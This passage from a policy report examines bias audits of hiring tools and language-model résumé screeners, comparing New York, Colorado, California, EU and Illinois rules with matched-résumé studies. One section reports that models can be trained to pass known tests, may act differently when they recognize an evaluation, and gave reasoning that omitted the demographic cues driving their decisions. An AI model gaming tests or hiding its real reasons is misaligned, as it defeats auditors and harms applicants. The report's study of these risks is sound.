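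Under a legal presumption, an audit's result can depend on who has to prove what. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a hypothesis test, in which one side's position stands until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. The tool in the earlier example had an impact ratio of 0.80, with a confidence interval of 0.59 to 1.09. If the law presumes the tool is fair, it passes because the interval includes 1. If the employer has to show that the true ratio is at least 0.80, the tool fails because the true ratio could be as low as 0.59.

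The choice also affects how much data employers will want to collect. If the law presumes fairness, an employer benefits from small samples and missing answers, because they make a gap harder to prove. An employer that has to prove fairness benefits from complete data instead, but small employers would struggle to meet that burden. Even if a tool's true selection rate were 50% for both groups, the employer would need about 315 applicants in each to have an 80% chance of proving that the ratio of selection rates was at least 0.80.

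In the United States, such a presumption would also conflict with the Justice Department's narrow reading of disparate-impact law and could push employers to adjust their decisions by race. Requiring an explanation seems the better choice for now. If a ratio at the cutoff in use was below 0.8, or a gap was statistically significant, the employer would have to publish what the tool measures, the evidence that the job requires it, and any alternatives it had considered. Gerchick and colleagues also want reports to state who reviewed the results and how the company makes decisions about bias. Employers might respond with boilerplate, and their lawyers would worry about giving plaintiffs more evidence. But readers could at least see whether an employer had any evidence that its tool works.

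The largest penalties should be for filing nothing or filing false information, not for reporting a low ratio. In the earlier made-up example, an employer with a low ratio would save money by publishing it if the chance of the full fine was at least 4%. With mandatory declarations and a registry, the regulator could find most missing filings by comparing the two.

### What other jurisdictions chose

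Few lawmakers have chosen a public bias audit. The table compares New York's mandate with four others as they stood in December 2026.

| Law | What it covers | What it requires | Who does the assessment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Some hiring and promotion tools | Yearly bias audit with a public summary | An independent auditor, whom the employer or vendor pays | Enforced since July 2023 |
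| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Tools that materially influence decisions on jobs, housing, credit, insurance and other important matters | Notice, an explanation after an unfavorable decision, correction of wrong data, and human review | No outside audit | Takes effect January 1, 2027; implementing rules in draft in October |
| California, privacy rules on automated decisions | Tools that replace human decisions in hiring and several other fields, at larger businesses | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | No outside bias audit; businesses assess privacy risks themselves | Final; take effect January 1, 2027 |
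| EU AI Act | High-risk systems, including those for hiring | An assessment before sale and after major changes, with monitoring afterward | The provider or, in some cases, an outside body | Hiring duties were due August 2, 2026; EU bodies agreed in May to delay the Act |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms and search engines | Yearly audit of compliance with the Act's duties, plus risk assessments | An independent auditor for the audit; the platform for the risk assessments | In force |

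Of these, only the Digital Services Act requires a yearly outside audit, as New York does, but it doesn't prescribe impact ratios. Platforms can keep the same auditor for up to ten consecutive years, compared with three in Gujarat. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, far larger than New York's.

California's rules are separate from its employment discrimination law, but they could still encourage testing. A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal for a tool it uses only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, provided the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on this exception would be wise to have evidence that the tool meets both conditions.

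Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required impact assessments, but the state repealed it before it took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the repeal to concerns about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. The replacement law drops the impact assessments and, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

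A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay even the narrower law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Colorado Attorney General scheduled a hearing on the draft rules for October 26, 2026, only about two months before the law is due to take effect (*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*).

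### Employers' objections to cost and conflicting rules

At that stage, business groups from technology, banking and other industries complained about the short deadline and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw points out that this promise isn't binding and leaves businesses unsure what to plan for. These objections concern notices and human review, but they would apply at least as strongly to a demanding audit.

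The complaint about conflicting rules is justified. An employer with offices in New York, Denver and Los Angeles could use one tool and face three definitions of when the law applies. Regulators could reduce the burden by agreeing on a common file of evidence containing the tool's version, the jobs, the cutoffs, the applicant counts and the logs. Each jurisdiction could then apply its own test to the same records, which the employer would assemble only once.

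Crenshaw also criticizes Colorado for publishing no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. Anyone proposing stricter bias audits should have to answer the same criticism, since access to models, random checks and separate tables for each position all cost money. A regulator could find out how much by introducing the new audit for a randomly chosen half of large employers a year before the rest. It could then compare the two groups' costs, filing rates and errors, much as the researchers did in Gujarat, and drop the requirements that were expensive and made little difference.

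## Audits of general-purpose AI models

Employers can screen résumés with a general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, instead of buying a hiring tool. A recruiter gives the model a job posting and a résumé and asks whether to interview the person. If the answer carries more weight than any other criterion, New York's Local Law 144 would presumably apply, as it does to a purpose-built screener. The employer would then need an audit of a model whose developer has never seen the employer's job postings and may not know about the hiring use.

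An employer that has just started using a model has no records for an auditor to count. Researchers have instead tested models with pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, a method economists have long used to study human recruiters.

### Changing the name on a résumé

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs in the United States. It created four pairs of applicants for each posting. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Every model received the same instruction to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering the applicant a phone interview. The table shows five of the models, with ratios calculated from the published rates.

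| Model and release date | Applicants advanced | White rate minus Black rate | Lower rate divided by higher | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 points | 0.98 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 points | 0.99 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 points | 0.93 | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 points | 1.00 | 7.4% |
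| Gemma-4-31B, March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 points | 0.99 | 2.3% |

GPT-3.5-turbo favored white applicants. None of the 13 later models did so to a statistically significant degree, and nine favored Black applicants, although two of those results lose significance after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, while ten later models favored women and two showed no clear difference. Claude 3 Haiku advanced only about a quarter of applicants and favored women by 5.8 percentage points, which gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79, the only one in the study below four-fifths.

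Matched pairs reveal gaps that an ordinary audit would miss. Gemma-4-31B gave the two applicants different answers in 547 of 24,024 pairs, favoring the Black applicant in 354 and the white applicant in 193. McNemar's test uses only those pairs:

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*),

where *b* and *c* are the numbers of pairs that favor each side. The result is 46.8, equivalent to a *z* of about 6.8. The usual z-test ignores the pairing and would give only about 1.5 for the same gap.

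The study clearly shows that results can change between model versions. An employer that moved from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini would have gone from a gap in favor of white applicants to one in favor of Black applicants. The evidence that a whole generation of models reversed direction is weaker, because the study included only one model from 2023. The paper also doesn't explain why GPT-oss-120b, given the same instructions, advanced 13% of applicants in the comparison by race but 45% in the comparison by sex.

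### Changing the instructions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave the same models different information about the job. Marks works at Anthropic, which makes one of the models they tested. They used about 110 real IT résumés and always told the models not to discriminate. When the rest of the prompt was simple, the gaps between demographic groups were close to zero.

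The researchers then added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored Black applicants over white ones by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for a smaller model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. When the researchers asked the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering, the gap disappeared, but it returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Wherever gaps appeared, they favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

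An auditor who tested only the simple instructions would have reported almost no gap, and reading the models' explanations wouldn't have helped. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the applicant's apparent race or sex, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

Hiding names does not reliably prevent bias, because the models also favored applicants who mentioned a historically Black college. Chen and Xiao (2026) found in *Beyond the Name* that nine models could usually infer an applicant's ethnic background from a short description of interests and community activities, but the inference had almost no effect on the applicant's score.

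### Where the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers ask the model to produce. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions that signaled different combinations of sex and ethnic group. Every model gave higher average estimates to the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. But the male versions also had words such as "decisive" where the female versions had words such as "empathetic". A smaller test used the same descriptive words for both sexes. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when they were told to act as a regular recruiter, but in only one of the four when they were told to act as a senior expert.

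The salary and interview results may be compatible. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but recommended paying her less. An audit of selection rates would show that the models favored women but would miss the difference in pay.

Other results do conflict. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that six small models gave women lower scores when the job ad used words such as "competitive". Ads that asked for "seamless cultural fit" and similar qualities lowered the scores of nonwhite candidates. The researchers, who work at the Japanese company Recruit, stated each candidate's sex or race instead of implying it with a name. A follow-up test showed that this label was the main cause. The models' small size may also have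 mattered.

The format of the test can create a disparity. Chen and Xiao asked models to compare versions of the same résumé with different hints about the applicant's background. When the models had to pick one, they mostly picked whichever came first, and a comparison with Anglo applicants produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the apparent disparity disappeared. An auditor who reported only the 0.39 ratio would have accused the models of severe bias because the test didn't allow ties.

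### What changes when the tool is a model

An auditor of a conventional hiring tool can count the results for a pool of real applicants. A general-purpose model has no such pool, since its users may ask it for recipes and code as well as opinions on résumés. An auditor of the model's developer therefore has to choose which uses to test, and the results will depend heavily on that choice.

The developer also controls only part of the system. Employers write the instructions, supply the job ads and decide what to do with the answers. Two employers using the same model version could get different gaps between groups, and neither the developer's audit nor one employer's audit would reveal the difference. Audits can also become outdated when developers update their models. The newest model that Gao and colleagues tested was eight months old by December 2026.

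A developer can train a model to pass a known test, for example by teaching it to give both applicants in each published résumé pair the same answer, without making it fairer to other applicants. Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have observed this in both open-weight and proprietary models, and according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), it can invalidate test results.

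Finally, many employers may depend on a few similar models. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models choose between pairs of applicants for 76 occupations. They compared each finished model with its base version, before the developer trained it to follow instructions. At least nine of the ten finished models usually rejected the same 17.3% of applicants, compared with 5.6% for the base versions. The researchers attribute most of this agreement to the finished models being better at recognizing qualifications. But the rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones, so age bias contributed too. Chen and Xiao warn against forcing models to choose, as this study did. But the researchers showed each pair in both orders and the applicants had different qualifications, so order is unlikely to explain the result.

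An audit of one model can't measure how often other models reject the same people. New York's tables leave out age, so they wouldn't show the age gap either.

### What Illinois will audit

The first US state law to require independent audits of the largest AI developers covers safety, not bias. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a yearly audit from January 1, 2028. It applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California and New York have similar safety laws, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

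The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Hiring discrimination falls outside this definition, even if a model rejects every woman who applies for a job.

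Each developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and related duties, such as publishing a report on each new model. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls for compliance.

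Illinois therefore requires an audit of the company's conduct rather than the model's behavior. If a developer promises in its framework to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the auditor should check that the developer ran the test and acted on the result as promised. The auditor doesn't have to repeat the test or judge its quality. New York, by contrast, requires figures on a tool's results but no check on how the employer manages it.

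A developer with strict commitments could get a worse report than one with undemanding commitments, which may encourage developers to promise less. But every framework must cover ten subjects, and the public can compare frameworks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from disclosure to outside verification, but the auditor verifies commitments that the developer largely wrote for itself.

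The law settles some questions about the audit and leaves others open:

| | What the law settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents | Which records to sample, and whether the auditor can query the model |
| Choice of auditor | The developer chooses and pays an auditor with relevant expertise; neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result | Whether a former adviser can become the auditor, and how long the same auditor can stay |
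| Publication | The developer must post a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the report | How detailed the summary must be, and who checks whether the redactions are justified |

Developers can stop auditors from copying documents or taking notes and require them to work on site. These limits protect trade secrets but would make it hard for anyone to check the auditors' work later. The report must at least describe the auditors' methods, the kind of information they reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

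A developer that doesn't have the audit done or doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of its annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

### What carries over from hiring audits

Illinois's first audits are more than a year away, so the comparisons below are inferences from hiring audits, not findings about audits of AI developers.

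It should also be hard to know who is covered in Illinois, though less so than in New York. From January 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement in Illinois, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. A developer missing from the list could still claim to be below the computing threshold, and outsiders would struggle to check. But probably few developers could be above the threshold, so the state could question each of them, which New York could hardly do with every employer in the city.

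Naming the version matters even more for models than for hiring tools. A useful report on a model's behavior would give the exact version, full instructions, settings and test date. Illinois requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a substantially modified model, but not a new audit until the next yearly one.

The way auditors are paid is likely to cause similar problems. In the Gujarat trial, auditors reported more truthfully when they were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and had their work checked. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still replace an auditor whose report it dislikes. Because there are so few large developers, an audit firm that loses one client could lose much of its business in this field.

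Illinois makes it harder than New York does for clients to keep an audit private after paying for it, because a developer must publish the report once the auditor delivers it. A developer could still commission a private trial audit first, or dismiss the auditor before there is a report. Requiring developers to tell the state whom they have hired, and when, would expose early dismissals. In audits of a model's behavior, the auditor should also disclose every set of instructions tested, since a firm could otherwise try many and publish only the best result.

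#### Sampling and metrics

An auditor of a general-purpose model has to sample instructions as well as applicants. An employer's auditor could take real applications, change the names and submit them to the model with the employer's own instructions. A developer's auditor could draw a random sample of hiring requests from usage logs, with privacy safeguards, and report results for common setups separately.

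A single average could hide large gaps, as pooling does in hiring audits. Suppose 80% of employers' requests use simple instructions that produce no gap, 15% include a company description that produces a gap of 9 points, and 5% also ask for only the best candidates, which produces a gap of 12 points. The average gap is about 2 points (0.15 × 9 + 0.05 × 12), although one request in five has a gap of at least 9 points.

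The impact ratio still works when a model answers yes or no, but it doesn't fit salary estimates or written summaries. It can also miss unstable decisions. GPT-5.4-mini showed almost no overall gap between Black and white applicants, yet it gave the two applicants in a pair different answers 7.4% of the time. In those pairs, it favored the Black applicant about as often as the white applicant, so the differences canceled out in the ratio.

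In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in nearly a million résumé summaries by four models. Changing an applicant's name altered the models' assessments and sometimes the simulated hiring decisions that followed, but it did not consistently favor any group. The researchers also ran every request twice, because a model can give different answers to identical requests. An audit should do the same and report how many more decisions change when the name is changed than when the same request is repeated.

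Testing a model with matched résumés can't replace an audit of real applicants. If a model harms women by marking down gaps in employment, changing the names won't reveal the harm, because both versions of each résumé have the same gap. An impact ratio for real applicants would reveal it. An employer with enough records should therefore use both tests.

#### Problems with no counterpart

An auditor who writes the résumés can avoid some problems of hiring audits, such as missing data on race or sex and groups that are too small. An auditor who wants 5,000 Native American applicants can create them, so there is no reason to exempt groups below 2% of the data. The auditor still needs to check that the model recognizes the groups. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the intended group, the models were right at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions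 but only 48% of the time for Native American ones.

For the catastrophic risks that concern Illinois, there are no groups to compare, and a low average failure rate gives little assurance because a single failure could cause a catastrophe. Random tests can also miss rare failures, as they can when checking an employer's logs. A model could handle 3,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests safely and still have a failure rate of about one in 1,000. If people made a million such requests a year, the model could give up to 1,000 dangerous answers.
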